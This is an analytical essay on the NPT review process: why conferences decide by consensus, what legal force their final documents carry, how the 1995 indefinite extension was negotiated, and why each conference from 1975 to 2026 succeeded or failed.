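The main difficulty, which a better timetable would not remove, is that a majority can adopt a paragraph telling the nuclear-weapon states to dismantle their weapons by a certain year but cannot make them do it. Ebo and Prizeman observe that opposition from those states could make an outcome impossible to carry out even if all other parties backed it. Most governments think a text adopted over such opposition would be politically weak, and according to the VCDNP explainer, they also fear long-term damage to the treaty.

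In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) observe that standard theories of voting assume somebody will enforce the result. An international organisation has no such enforcer because its members are sovereign, so a voting rule works only if those who lose a vote still choose to comply. Their formal model identifies conditions under which members do best to adopt unanimity, and a working-paper version (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) found unanimity to be the best system for a wide range of cases.

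The reasoning behind models of this kind can be sketched with a little notation, which is a simplification and not the paper's own. Suppose that complying with a lost vote costs a government an amount c now. Continued cooperation is worth b to it in every later year, and it values each year's benefit at a fraction δ of the year before. If defying the vote would end the cooperation, the government complies only when

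c ≤ δb / (1 − δ).

With b = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9. A government in this position would accept an unwelcome duty to publish a report if complying meant a loss of 2, because it would lose more by leaving. It would refuse to give up an arsenal that it values at 50. Under unanimity the problem does not arise, because a government can block any decision that it expects to lose by. But a government can then also block decisions that would benefit most members.

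The sketch is probably too hopeful about majority voting in the NPT. It assumes that cooperation ends when a state defies a vote. But the other parties want the ban on new nuclear powers for their own safety, so they would be unlikely to abandon the treaty to punish a nuclear-weapon state for ignoring a resolution. That state could expect to keep most of the treaty's benefits.

The argument is weaker for procedural decisions. A government loses little if it is outvoted on an agenda or a meeting date, so it will probably accept the result, and the NPT's rules allow majority votes on such matters. The refusal to use even those rules looks more like a habit that states protect because each may one day need to avoid being outvoted.

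Outside the NPT, supporters of a complete ban negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 under rules that allowed voting. They adopted it by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. None of the nuclear-weapon states took part, and France said later that year that the treaty would not lead to any weapons being dismantled. Voting gave the majority a treaty, but the nuclear-armed states could ignore it. Although their rules also permit votes, the treaty's members made every decision at their first three meetings by consensus.

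The General Assembly adopted both the NPT and, in 1996, the test-ban treaty by vote. But a government that votes against a new treaty can decline to join it. At a review conference, the outvoted states are already parties, and the majority wants something from those states in particular.

### The complaint that consensus has become a veto

Some governments think that respect for consensus now helps states obstruct decisions. Mexico told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2024 that consensus could no longer be seen as an imperative, and complained of a "veto power" that serves a few states. Mexico was mainly criticizing the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating body in Geneva, which has a strict consensus rule and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years. Canada complained at the Conference in January 2025 of "de facto vetoes".

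Mexico's complaint applies only partly to the NPT. The rules allow the parties to proceed despite a lone objector, so the veto exists because they choose not to do so. Parties other than the nuclear-weapon states can also block decisions, and some have refused to join a consensus. The complaint is strongest where a decision requires nothing of the objector, such as how to organise a debate, and weakest on disarmament, where the objector may be the only state able to do what the text requires.

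Agreement gets harder as more states take part. If each of 130 states had an independent 1% chance of objecting, the chance that none would object is about 27% (0.99^130). With 40 states, it would be about 67%. If each state's chance of objecting were 2%, the chance that all 130 would agree would fall to about 7%.

In practice, states' objections depend on one another, because few governments want to block a text alone. A government that expects to be alone may keep its doubts to itself, and one that sees a powerful ally object may decide that it is safe to object too. Objections therefore tend to come in groups or not at all, which makes the chance that no state objects higher than the calculated figure. The risk of objection also varies widely between states. If 127 of the states would never object and the other three each had a 35% chance of doing so, independently of each other, the chance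 of no objection would again be about 27%. In that case, the conference president would do better to spend the last week with those three delegations than with all 130.

States' reluctance to be the only objector also makes a failed conference hard to interpret. Ebo and Prizeman note that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, which makes the opposition look smaller than it is. Something similar may have happened in 2026. Wan argues that the official explanation, a dispute over one reference to Iran, hid the shortcomings of the draft as a whole. Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference to the draft even among the treaty's traditional supporters. Because Viet never tabled the text, none of those governments had to say whether they would accept it.

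## What a review conference can decide and what legal force it has

Article VIII(3) of the NPT requires the parties to review the treaty, but not to agree on anything or publish a text. *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman 2026), a paper for the British think tank BASIC, notes that every conference has still tried to produce an agreed document or declaration. Until 1990 these texts were mostly about how the treaty had worked. Since 1995 the parties have also wanted a programme for the next review cycle, preferably in the same document.

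A review can have six kinds of result, and one conference can produce several of them:

- A review of past performance. In 1975 the parties declared that all of them had faithfully observed the provisions against the spread of nuclear weapons, but expressed serious concern about the continuing arms race.
- A reading of what an article means. The International Law Commission (2018), the UN's expert body on international law, gives an example from the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1991 its parties specified that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as to humans.
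- A plan of future action, such as the 64 actions that the NPT's parties agreed on in 2010.
- An institutional or procedural decision. The 2022 conference failed on substance but set up a working group on improving the reviews, open to all parties, and arranged a one-time contribution to pay for it.
- A president's paper, which describes the discussion or proposes a text without the parties' agreement.
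- A bare procedural report on the conference's organisation and work. Those of 2015 and 2022 state that the parties could not agree on substance "despite intensive consultations".

A document's title does not reliably show which of these it contains. The excerpts in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) show that both procedural reports are headed "Final Document". Many paragraphs in the review section of the 2010 final document open with words such as "The Conference reaffirms", but according to a note at the top, the president alone is responsible for the section. The NPT Review Conference's *Final document* of 1975 has an annex of interpretative statements alongside the agreed declaration. Anyone who quotes a final document therefore has to check who agreed to the passage.

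### Why a review cannot change the treaty

Changing the treaty's text requires the separate amendment procedure in the first two paragraphs of Article VIII. A majority of all parties (at least 96 of the present 191) must approve the amendment, including every nuclear-weapon state and every party that was on the IAEA's board on the day the depositary governments circulated the proposed text. A majority of all parties, again including all of those states, must then ratify it.

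The IAEA's board has 35 seats. A few may belong to countries outside the NPT, such as India, but each of the other some thirty governments can block an amendment. Even a government that votes for the text can still block it by failing to ratify it, for instance if its parliament refuses. The parties have never amended the NPT.

A review conference cannot bypass this procedure. Some treaties let a meeting of the parties tighten technical limits without new ratifications, as the Montreal Protocol does for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the NPT gives its conferences no such power.

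International law leaves the parties a little room to change the treaty informally, by agreeing on a new rule and then following it. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, allows parties to amend a treaty by agreement and does not require a particular form. But when governments negotiated that convention, they voted 53 to 15, with 26 abstentions, to delete a draft article under which the parties' later practice could have modified a treaty. The International Law Commission concludes that states have not generally recognised this way of modifying a treaty. It presumes that parties who reach a later agreement about a treaty mean to interpret it, unless there is evidence that they meant to amend it.

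### How an agreed text can still matter in law

A review conference may have legal effect by influencing how the treaty is interpreted. Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" about its interpretation or application, together with its wording, context and purpose. They must also take into account later practice in applying the treaty that establishes such an agreement. Some NPT parties have never joined the Vienna Convention, but these rules also apply as customary international law.

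Even if a subsequent agreement is not legally binding, a court would use it as evidence of what the binding treaty means. This could matter a great deal for Article VI, which obliges the parties to negotiate on "effective measures" for disarmament without naming any. Hayashi (2020), in *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Nuclear Disarmament*, explains that if the measures agreed at review conferences defined those words, the nuclear-weapon states would have much less freedom to choose how and when to disarm. Several scholars who accept this reading conclude that those states are violating the treaty.

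The International Law Commission finished a set of conclusions in 2018 to guide interpreters of treaties. Conclusion 11 covers how to assess texts adopted at meetings where parties review or implement a treaty, and the Commission's commentary gives the NPT's review conferences as an example. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019) has the full wording of the conclusions in its annex.

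Under this conclusion, the legal effect of a decision depends first on the treaty and the conference's rules of procedure. A decision counts under Article 31(3) only to the extent that it expresses "agreement in substance between the parties" about what the treaty means. Consensus can express such an agreement but does not prove that one exists. The Commission adds that these decisions often offer only a range of practical options for carrying out a treaty, and the parties often don't intend them to have any particular legal significance.

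The 1991 text on biological weapons is a fairly easy case, because the parties said which living things a general phrase in the ban protects. A harder case arose under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. An amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, but they disagreed about whether this meant the parties at the time of adoption or the current parties. After debating whether the choice required a formal amendment, they agreed by consensus to use the time of adoption. Japan said it preferred the other reading and accepted this one "only in this particular instance". A state can therefore agree to an interpretation while limiting how far others may rely on its agreement.

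### One NPT passage put to the test

In 2000 the NPT review conference agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. In one of them, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to "accomplish the total elimination of their nuclear arsenals". The same sentence links this to nuclear disarmament, to which all parties "are committed under article VI".

It is unclear whether the parties meant the undertaking as an interpretation of Article VI. They introduced the list as steps to implement the article, which sounds more like a programme than a definition, but Article 31(3) also covers agreements on how to apply a treaty. The undertaking is also closer to an interpretation than most of the other steps, because it describes the result the article is meant to produce, whereas a step such as ratifying the test-ban treaty is something a government might do to carry out the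 article. However, the undertaking could mean either that Article VI itself requires the elimination of arsenals or only that elimination would contribute to the disarmament the article already mentions. The Commission gives more weight to agreements that are clear and specific, so this ambiguity reduces the undertaking's weight.

The parties may not all have accepted it, because only 158 of the 187 attended the 2000 conference. Hayashi treats the absences as a defect, since an agreement "between the parties" means all of them. The Netherlands argued in 2018 that a decision made under a treaty's own rules can count even if some parties are absent. One could also treat the absent states' silence as acceptance, but the Commission accepts that inference only where the circumstances called for a reaction. The objection seems rather technical here, because the passage would restrict the freedom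 of action of the five nuclear-weapon states, all of which attended.

Hayashi's more serious objection is that the parties never agreed in substance, even though nobody broke the consensus. The nuclear-weapon states regularly affirm Article VI and point to the warheads they have given up, but they do not accept that the agreed steps are compulsory. In May 2003 the United States told a preparatory session that it was a mistake to treat strict adherence to the thirteen steps as the only way to fulfil Article VI. Hayashi concludes that the texts of 1995, 2000 and 2010 all fail the test.

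This conclusion is convincing for the list of steps but less so for the undertaking. The statements that Hayashi quotes date from 2003 and later, so they are indirect evidence of what governments accepted in May 2000, though they may reveal what those governments had believed all along. According to the Commission's commentary, a later disagreement does not normally cancel an earlier shared interpretation, because good faith prevents a party from simply disavowing the expectations it helped to create. The American statement of 2003 was about the means of disarming and did not reject the goal of elimination. The parties also reaffirmed the undertaking in 2010.

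Even if the undertaking passed the test, it would have a limited effect. It would support the view that Article VI aims at eliminating nuclear weapons, but it sets no deadline that a court could find a state had missed.

The International Court of Justice had already taken a partly similar view in a 1996 advisory opinion, before the 2000 text existed. It found an obligation to pursue and "bring to a conclusion" disarmament negotiations, a reading that drew considerable criticism from lawyers. The Marshall Islands later sued the United Kingdom in the same court and argued that the review conferences' final documents were subsequent agreements or practice on Article VI. The court dismissed the case in 2016 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the argument.

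A text that does not establish agreement among all the parties on what the treaty means can still have some legal use. Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter may use the practice of only some of the parties as a supplementary aid, for example to settle an ambiguity, but it carries less weight than an agreement of all of them.

### The dispute over "politically binding" commitments

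Diplomats often describe the agreed texts as politically binding. Ignoring a politically binding promise does not in itself break the treaty, but other governments can demand an explanation. Dhanapala (1996), in *A Strengthened Review Process for the NPT*, uses the term for the decisions of the 1995 conference, where he presided. In his closing speech, he told delegates that the difference between legally and politically binding mattered less than carrying out what they had agreed. The parties have argued about that difference ever since.

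Many non-nuclear-weapon states treat the texts as standing obligations. In 2018 the New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) said the parties had agreed that the measures of 1995, 2000 and 2010 were necessary to carry out Article VI. According to Hayashi, the nuclear-weapon states see the measures as options at most. They think the pace of disarmament has to depend on international conditions, which they claim the right to judge for themselves. On this view, a commitment reflects the conditions when it was made and may lapse when they change.

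The argument that these obligations still stand is largely that other states relied on them. Any nuclear-weapon state at those conferences could have objected to the texts, and none did. The other parties agreed in 1995 to make the treaty permanent, and they cannot reverse that decision on the grounds that security has worsened. If a government could cancel a commitment by saying that circumstances had changed, other governments would have little reason to make concessions in return for the next one.

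The nuclear-weapon states can reply that Article VIII sets out how the parties take on new legal duties, and that it requires ratification. Their delegates accepted the review texts on the understanding that the texts were political. If consensus texts later became legally binding, governments would be even more reluctant to agree to them. Events can also make a specific promise impossible to carry out as written. One of the steps of 2000 called for preserving the 1972 treaty between Washington and Moscow that limited missile defences, but the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002.

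This second argument works well against steps tied to a particular treaty or negotiation, but it is much weaker against the undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals, which specifies no treaty or date. Changed conditions might justify slower progress towards elimination, but they don't obviously release anyone from the undertaking.

The two sides also have no agreed way to decide when a political commitment has expired. The law on fundamental changes of circumstances sets a strict test for withdrawing from a treaty, but it was not written for political commitments. The clearest way to retire an old commitment would be to replace it with a new consensus text, but states that value the old one have a reason to block any replacement they consider weaker.

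### What remains when a conference fails

A failed conference leaves the treaty in force and unchanged. Article VIII does not require a successful review for the treaty to remain in force, and the treaty has had no expiry date since the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

An unadopted draft does not become an agreement, even if most of it was uncontroversial. In 1980 and 1990, for example, the main committees produced some paragraphs without square brackets. Hartwell and Spilman regard these as consensus language in practice. Later delegates could reuse the paragraphs but could not cite them as decisions of the conference.

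Texts agreed at earlier review conferences stay on record, and the 2026 agenda still referred to those of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Hartwell and Spilman warn that the status of such commitments may become more contested as they get older.

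## The 1995 bargain: permanent extension in return for stronger reviews

The oldest commitments on the 2026 agenda date from 1995, when the parties also had to decide how long the NPT would last. After the treaty's first twenty-five years, Article X(2) let a majority choose whether it should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". They could not end the treaty at once, but a single short extension might have ended it a few years later, because the article provides for only one conference to decide on extension.

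Michal Onderco explains in *Networked Nonproliferation* that by 1995 the European governments that had insisted on a limited term, partly out of concern for their nuclear industries, no longer objected to a permanent treaty. The United States had given them security guarantees and conventional military help, and several of them, especially Germany, had come to see nuclear weapons as undesirable. The remaining opponents were mostly non-aligned countries. They complained less about the spread of nuclear weapons than about slow progress on disarmament under Article VI.

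### The options

Governments put forward six main ways of extending the treaty, some in the preparatory meetings and some at the conference.

| Option | What would happen later | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite extension without conditions | The treaty never expires | Western and East European states, with many non-aligned ones |
| Indefinite extension with a list of disarmament and other measures | The treaty never expires | Mexico |
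| Rolling 25-year periods, "red light" | Each period follows automatically unless a majority votes against it | Eleven non-aligned states led by Indonesia |
| Rolling 25-year periods, "green light" | Each period needs a majority vote in favour | South Africa, before the conference |
| 25 years, then another extension conference | The parties choose again | Venezuela |
| One fixed period | The treaty expires at the end | Nigeria |

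If the parties cannot agree or cannot meet, the treaty expires under the green-light rolling option and continues under the red-light one. Venezuela's plan faced the objection that the treaty gave no explicit authority for a second extension conference.

The non-aligned group had over 100 members among the 178 parties, enough to decide the matter. Thomas Graham, a senior member of the American delegation, later wrote that no option could have prevailed against the group's coordinated opposition. But its members did not coordinate. When their ministers met in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference, Benin and South Africa led the support for indefinite extension, and the meeting ended without a common position. By then, supporters of indefinite extension had lobbied almost every government. According to Dhanapala and Rydell, the Canadian ambassador Christopher Westdal admitted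 afterwards that powerful countries had applied pressure.

### How the parties avoided a vote

A proposal needed 90 votes to pass, because the rules required a majority of all 178 parties, including the three that did not attend. In the opening speeches, the Acronym Institute counted 79 speakers in favour of indefinite extension, too few to settle the matter, and 35 of them explicitly wanted no conditions. Canada then collected signatures, and on 5 May it submitted a draft for unconditional, indefinite extension with 104 co-sponsors.

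The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Rules of Procedure* (1995) provided for an unusual ballot if the parties failed to reach consensus. Each party would vote for one proposal. If none won a majority, the parties would drop the least popular and vote again. The conference could not close until a proposal won.

The parties never agreed on whether this ballot would be secret. The non-aligned group wanted secrecy to protect its members from pressure, while the Western and East European groups wanted an open vote. Secrecy could have changed the result, because Canada's draft had only about fifteen more supporters than it needed, and many of them also liked Mexico's version, which would have made the treaty permanent but required more of the nuclear-weapon states. If a modest number had defected, Canada's draft would have fallen short of a majority in the first round.

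Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided, wanted to avoid a vote because he thought a split over the treaty's duration would suggest that its members lacked confidence in it. He negotiated with a group of 25 delegations, whose regional coordinators reported back to the other delegations. He started from a speech given on 19 April by Alfred Nzo, the foreign minister of South Africa, which had recently given up its nuclear weapons. Nzo supported indefinite extension but also proposed a stronger review process and a set of principles to serve as a "yardstick" for the parties' conduct.

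Dhanapala's early draft of the extension decision had the conference decide "by consensus" that a majority favoured permanent extension. He dropped those two words because some governments wanted to distinguish between agreeing to a permanent treaty and agreeing that most parties wanted one. In the final wording, the treaty continues indefinitely "as a majority exists" for that outcome. Governments that disliked a permanent treaty could accept this as a statement of fact. The conference adopted the decision without a vote on 11 May 1995.

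### The package

The NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) adopted four texts on the same day. Decision 1 strengthened the reviews, Decision 2 set out principles and objectives, and Decision 3 extended the treaty. The fourth text was a resolution on the Middle East. Of the three decisions, Dhanapala called only Decision 3 legally binding.

Decision 2 has twenty paragraphs, and the most important ones concern disarmament. The parties agreed on three measures:

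- to complete negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban no later than 1996;
- to begin negotiations immediately on a ban on producing fissile material, such as plutonium, for nuclear weapons;
- for the nuclear-weapon states, to pursue "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with the ultimate goal of eliminating them.

Only the first measure has a deadline. Decision 2 also includes a paragraph on exports, under which non-nuclear-weapon states should receive new supplies of nuclear material and specialised equipment only if they accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

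The Middle East resolution came last and nearly undid the agreement. Egypt had told the United States in 1994 that it would oppose even a long extension unless Israel took a concrete step towards joining the treaty. On 9 May fourteen Arab states proposed a resolution that named Israel and its nuclear facilities. Delegations could not agree to name Israel, either alone or with the other countries in the region still outside the treaty (Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates).

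The compromise calls on all Middle Eastern states outside the treaty, "without exception", to join it. It also urges practical steps towards a regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and asks the nuclear-weapon states in particular to help establish it. The Arab sponsors would not put their names to this softer text, so the three depositary governments sponsored it, and Arab states held them to it at later conferences.

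Decision 3 refers to the first two decisions in its preamble but does not mention the Middle East resolution. Dhanapala and Rydell still treat all four texts as one package, because Dhanapala believed that the parties would not have extended the treaty without a vote if the Middle East dispute had remained open. However, the sentence that extends the treaty contains no conditions, so the treaty would still be permanent even if governments broke every promise in the other three texts.

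### What Decision 1 changed

Decision 1 kept review conferences five years apart and had the Preparatory Committee meet for ten working days in each of the three years before a conference. Dhanapala had first suggested one-week sessions, but Indonesia asked for more time. The committee that prepared the 1995 conference had been the first to exchange views on substantive issues, and Decision 1 made this a regular task.

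Decision 1 also made the contents of Decision 2 a subject for the preparatory sessions. Non-nuclear-weapon states that wanted to follow progress on the test ban or on arsenals could now question the nuclear-weapon states in three separate years before each conference.

The conferences now had to "look forward as well as back". They had to evaluate the previous period, including whether the parties had kept their undertakings, and then identify where and how to make further progress. Westdal summed up the result as "permanence with accountability". But if a conference tries to put its assessment of the past and its plan for the future in one document, governments have to agree on both, and a dispute over either can block the whole text.

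Decision 1 left out some stronger proposals. Mexico had wanted the reviews to set goals with specific time-frames where possible, and to create "mechanisms" for negotiating between conferences. South Africa had suggested a committee, open to all parties, that would work on improving the reviews between conferences. The NPT also still had no secretariat or executive council of its own, which Dhanapala and Rydell count among the treaty's greatest liabilities. Decision 1 therefore gave the parties more occasions to discuss broken promises, but no new way to respond to them.

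The 1995 conference could not complete its own review of the previous five years. The extension had taken up much of the time and attention, and the parties failed to agree on a final declaration.

### Koremenos's model of limited terms

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos offers an explanation for why states would give a treaty a limited term and make it permanent later, using the NPT as a detailed case study. In her model, states expect to gain from an agreement but do not know how the gains will be divided until they have lived under it for some time. A limited term lets them renegotiate with better information.

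A limited term becomes more valuable as the division of gains becomes more uncertain, but less valuable as noise increases. Koremenos uses "noise" to mean changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, which make it harder to learn how the agreement is working.

A blogger's reading notes, *Barbara Koremenos. 2001. Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2011), describe the simplest version of the model. Two states choose between one agreement lasting two periods and two one-period agreements with a renegotiation in between. They lose something by renegotiating or by breaking an agreement. They are also risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average gain. In the longer version, they may choose a limited agreement followed by a permanent one, as the NPT's parties did.

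Suppose, for example, that an agreement produces a total gain of 10 in each of two periods. The two states want to share it equally, but one will get 9 and the other 1, and at the start neither knows which. Each state is risk-averse and values a gain of *x* at √*x*. Each state's expected value for one period is then (√9 + √1) / 2 = 2, so a permanent agreement is worth 4 to each over the two periods.

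With a limited term, the first period is again worth 2. The states then see who has gained and restore the equal split, at a cost of *k* to each. The limited term is worth

2 + √(5 − *k*).

This is more than 4 whenever *k* is less than 1. The table uses a cost of 0.4 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Division of gains | Permanent agreement | Limited term | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
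| 9 to 1, and the states learn who gained | 4.00 | 4.14 | Limited term |
| 6 to 4, and the states learn who gained | 4.45 | 4.37 | Permanent agreement |
| 9 to 1, but noise prevents them from learning | 4.00 | 3.85 | Permanent agreement |

In the second case, there is too little inequality to justify another negotiation. In the third, the states take on the burden of renegotiating but cannot tell what to correct.

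The example also depends on the first agreement expiring. The state that received 9 accepts an equal split because it would otherwise get nothing. Under a permanent agreement, it could refuse and keep its 9, so a review without an expiry date would give the other state much less bargaining power.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, describes how a limited term helped the coffee trade. In 1962 Brazil and Colombia wanted to protect their large shares of the export quotas, while African producers expected to grow, and both sides could accept the quotas because they were temporary. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one, but cooperation continued.

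The NPT is a less tidy example because the 1995 conference could extend the treaty but not rewrite its obligations. The parties could adjust the bargain only by making additional promises, such as those in Decision 2. It is hard to say how much they had learned about the treaty itself. According to the blogger's notes, European fears that the NPT would block European integration had proved groundless. Onderco gives more weight to American protection and changing attitudes to nuclear weapons. Those could have reassured European governments even if they had learned little about how the treaty worked, a problem Koremenos calls noise.

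### Did the non-nuclear-weapon states give up their leverage?

Critics of permanent extension argued that the nuclear-weapon states would have a stronger reason to disarm if the other parties might one day refuse to renew the treaty. Dhanapala, the conference president who arranged the permanent extension, agreed with them. He had personally preferred a rolling 25-year extension that a majority could stop.

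Events before the conference support the critics. The 1990 review had broken down over a test ban. As the extension decision approached, the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave a future test-ban treaty after ten years, and Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the conference opened, the UN Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances for the non-nuclear-weapon states. The end of the Cold War had made such concessions easier, so the extension decision does not fully explain them. But Dhanapala and Rydell say that American arms-control officials saw the test ban as crucial to winning the extension.

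Supporters of permanent extension feared that the treaty would otherwise face repeated threats of expiry. Governments that expected the NPT to end might start preparing for that day. This was the old American "eight months pregnant" argument applied to a longer period. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme and North Korea's threat to leave the treaty had made the danger more concrete.

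This is a strong objection to a green-light extension. A 25-year period starting in 1995 would have ended in 2020, when the pandemic prevented the parties from meeting, and without a vote the treaty could have lapsed by accident. Indonesia's red-light option would have avoided this problem. The treaty would have ended only if a majority of governments had voted against renewal, and most governments rely on it to keep their neighbours from acquiring nuclear weapons.

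For the same reason, the critics probably overstate the leverage. The non-nuclear-weapon states would have hurt themselves by ending the treaty, so the nuclear-weapon states could doubt that they would do it. The critics are largely right that the non-nuclear-weapon states had nothing to withhold at later reviews, but the four reviews before 1995 had no power over the treaty's duration either. Two of those four failed to agree on a final declaration, and by some estimates the world had more nuclear weapons in 1995 than when the treaty opened for signature. By agreeing to permanent extension, the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up a chance to apply pressure once every 25 years.

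The states that had not backed Canada's proposal for permanent extension were in a weak position to demand more in return for it. The proposal appeared to have enough votes to pass, so they could threaten little more than a public split. They used that threat to obtain promises about disarmament and reviews, but the exchange had the same unequal timing as the original treaty, because the extension took effect immediately while the promises depended on what the nuclear-weapon states did later.

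A dissatisfied party can still threaten to withdraw under Article X(1), an outcome Dhanapala and Rydell call a nightmare. But a government that withdraws acts alone and invites suspicion that it wants nuclear weapons, whereas a vote on extension would have let dissatisfied governments act together while staying in the treaty.

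## The eleven NPT conferences from 1975 to 2026

Two of the four review conferences held before the treaty became permanent in 1995 produced an agreed final document, as did two of the six held since. The 1995 conference is counted separately because the parties adopted a package of decisions there but no final declaration.

| Year | Result | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Agreed | The continuing nuclear arms race |
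| 1980 | No agreement | Disarmament under Article VI, a nuclear test ban and security assurances |
| 1985 | Agreed, with a separate text for divisive issues | A test ban, a freeze on arsenals and attacks on nuclear facilities |
| 1990 | No agreement | A commitment to negotiate a test ban |
| 1995 | Package of decisions, no final declaration | The treaty's duration, disarmament and the Middle East |
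| 2000 | Agreed | How to carry out Article VI |
| 2005 | No agreement | The agenda and the standing of the promises made in 2000 |
| 2010 | Agreed action plan, with a separate review by the president | How well the parties had carried out the treaty |
| 2015 | No agreement | A conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | No agreement | The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine |
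| 2026 | No agreement | Iran's nuclear programme |

The third column is simplified, since governments usually had several objections to a text that failed. Still, the subject of the disputes has changed. Disputes over disarmament caused the failures of 1980 and 1990 and contributed to the one in 2005, while the last three conferences ended in arguments about particular places.

### How four conferences reached agreement

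The 1975 conference adopted a fairly short declaration, which Hartwell and Spilman attribute to strong leadership by its Swedish president. Since 1970, the treaty had gained members and governments had concluded several arms-limitation agreements, so the parties could welcome progress and complain about the arms race in the same text.

Conditions were much worse in 1985. According to Chatham House, nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak, Israel had destroyed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq, and countries outside the treaty, such as South Africa and Brazil, were causing serious concern. The conference's Egyptian president relied on informal consultations. The parties then moved the most divisive issues from the final declaration to a separate document. Those issues included a test ban, a "freeze" on nuclear arsenals and attacks on nuclear facilities.

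Under consensus, a government that cannot accept one paragraph has to block the whole text. Moving that paragraph to a separate document, as happened in 1985, allows the government to let the rest through. The states that wanted the paragraph lose some of its authority but keep a written record of the issue. In the text that remained in 1985, the parties criticised the lack of progress on disarmament and still declared "their conviction that the Treaty is essential to international peace and security".

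The agreement of 2000 is harder to explain. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the test-ban treaty had still not entered into force. Yet the parties agreed on both a review of the past and the thirteen steps towards disarmament, without moving the hard parts into another document. Hartwell and Spilman see this as a sign of what the strengthened review process of 1995 could achieve. That seems generous, because all three preparatory sessions, the main part of the reform, had ended without agreed recommendations. A simpler explanation may be that this was the first review since the treaty became permanent, and the nuclear-weapon states had reason to show the others that this had not been a mistake.

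In 2010 the parties split the final document in two. They agreed on the 64-point action plan by consensus, while the president took responsibility for a 122-paragraph review of the treaty's operation. Excerpts collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies show that the review included opposing positions without requiring either side to accept the other's. For example, states disagreed about the additional protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The president recorded that "numerous States" saw its measures as an integral part of safeguards, and also that each state was free to decide whether to conclude one.

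He handled non-compliance in the same way. Governments were already worried about Iran's nuclear programme in 2010, but the paragraph on non-compliance mentions only the concerns of "numerous States parties" and names no country. In 2026 the parties could not agree on a paragraph that named a country.

Hartwell and Spilman write that the 2010 conference broke with a 35-year assumption that the parties should produce one unified document or nothing. This overstates the novelty, since their own history includes the separate text of 1985 and the package of 1995. Political conditions also favoured agreement in 2010. President Obama had spoken in Prague in favour of a world without nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia were making progress on arms control again. Splitting the document made it easier for governments to agree when they already wanted to, but it is less clear that the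 split could have produced an agreement without those conditions.

### 1980, 1990 and 2005

The 1980 conference met after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when relations between Washington and Moscow were in sharp decline. The non-aligned countries were divided too, partly by rising tension between Iran and Iraq. But a dispute between the nuclear-weapon states and the rest over Article VI prevented a declaration. Many non-nuclear-weapon states thought the nuclear powers had not met their obligations under the article and wanted the conference to urge them to move faster.

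Ten years later the argument had narrowed to a test ban. A group of non-nuclear-weapon states led by Mexico wanted a clear commitment to negotiate one. The Soviet Union supported them, but the United States and Britain at first resisted binding language. A compromise had wide support until the American delegation insisted on adding a qualification about "step-by-step negotiations", which Mexico's group rejected.

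Mexico's group gave up a whole declaration over a few words because the qualification would have weakened the one thing it wanted. A government can take the steps in a step-by-step negotiation as slowly as it likes. The group could also wait, because the United States would need votes to extend the treaty in 1995. That year the parties set a deadline for a test ban, which was more than the 1990 compromise had offered.

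Observers had expected the 2005 conference to succeed, but the political scientist Harald Müller called it the biggest failure in the treaty's history. Non-nuclear-weapon states wanted to build on the thirteen steps of 2000, but the American delegation would not accept them even as a starting point. Many delegations were also unhappy that so little had followed from the 1995 resolution on the Middle East. None of the main committees agreed on any substantive text, and the conference ended with a technical report that had the unagreed drafts on disarmament attached.

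The long dispute over the 2005 agenda was probably part of the same quarrel, since an agenda that cited the 2000 document would have confirmed its standing. The parties had disagreed in 1980 and 1990 about what the nuclear-weapon states should promise next, but in 2005 they disagreed about whether an existing promise still applied. That kind of disagreement does more damage to a review process because it gives the parties less reason to rely on any future promise.

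### 2015: a zone in the Middle East

The president of the 2015 conference had no committee reports to work from and had to assemble an outcome. A consolidated draft appeared only on the last day, and the United States blocked it over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

The idea for the zone came from the 1995 resolution, and Arab governments had waited twenty years for results. Israel, whose participation would matter most, was outside the treaty and had no vote at the conference. The United States had one, so any agreement on the zone depended on terms it would accept on Israel's behalf.

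Some observers doubt that the zone was the whole explanation. Hartwell and Spilman report that, by another account, so many delegations disliked the draft that it might have failed even with a deal on the Middle East. Nobody can settle this now, because governments had only hours to read the text, and once the United States had objected, the others did not have to say whether they would have accepted it.

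### 2022: the Zaporizhzhia plant

Expectations were low in 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, but the parties came close to an agreement. The draft had 187 paragraphs reviewing the past and 102 on future action. It offered little on disarmament, which disappointed non-nuclear-weapon states. According to Hartwell and Spilman, critical governments were still prepared to accept it because they wanted to strengthen the treaty and the parties had gone more than a decade without an agreed document.

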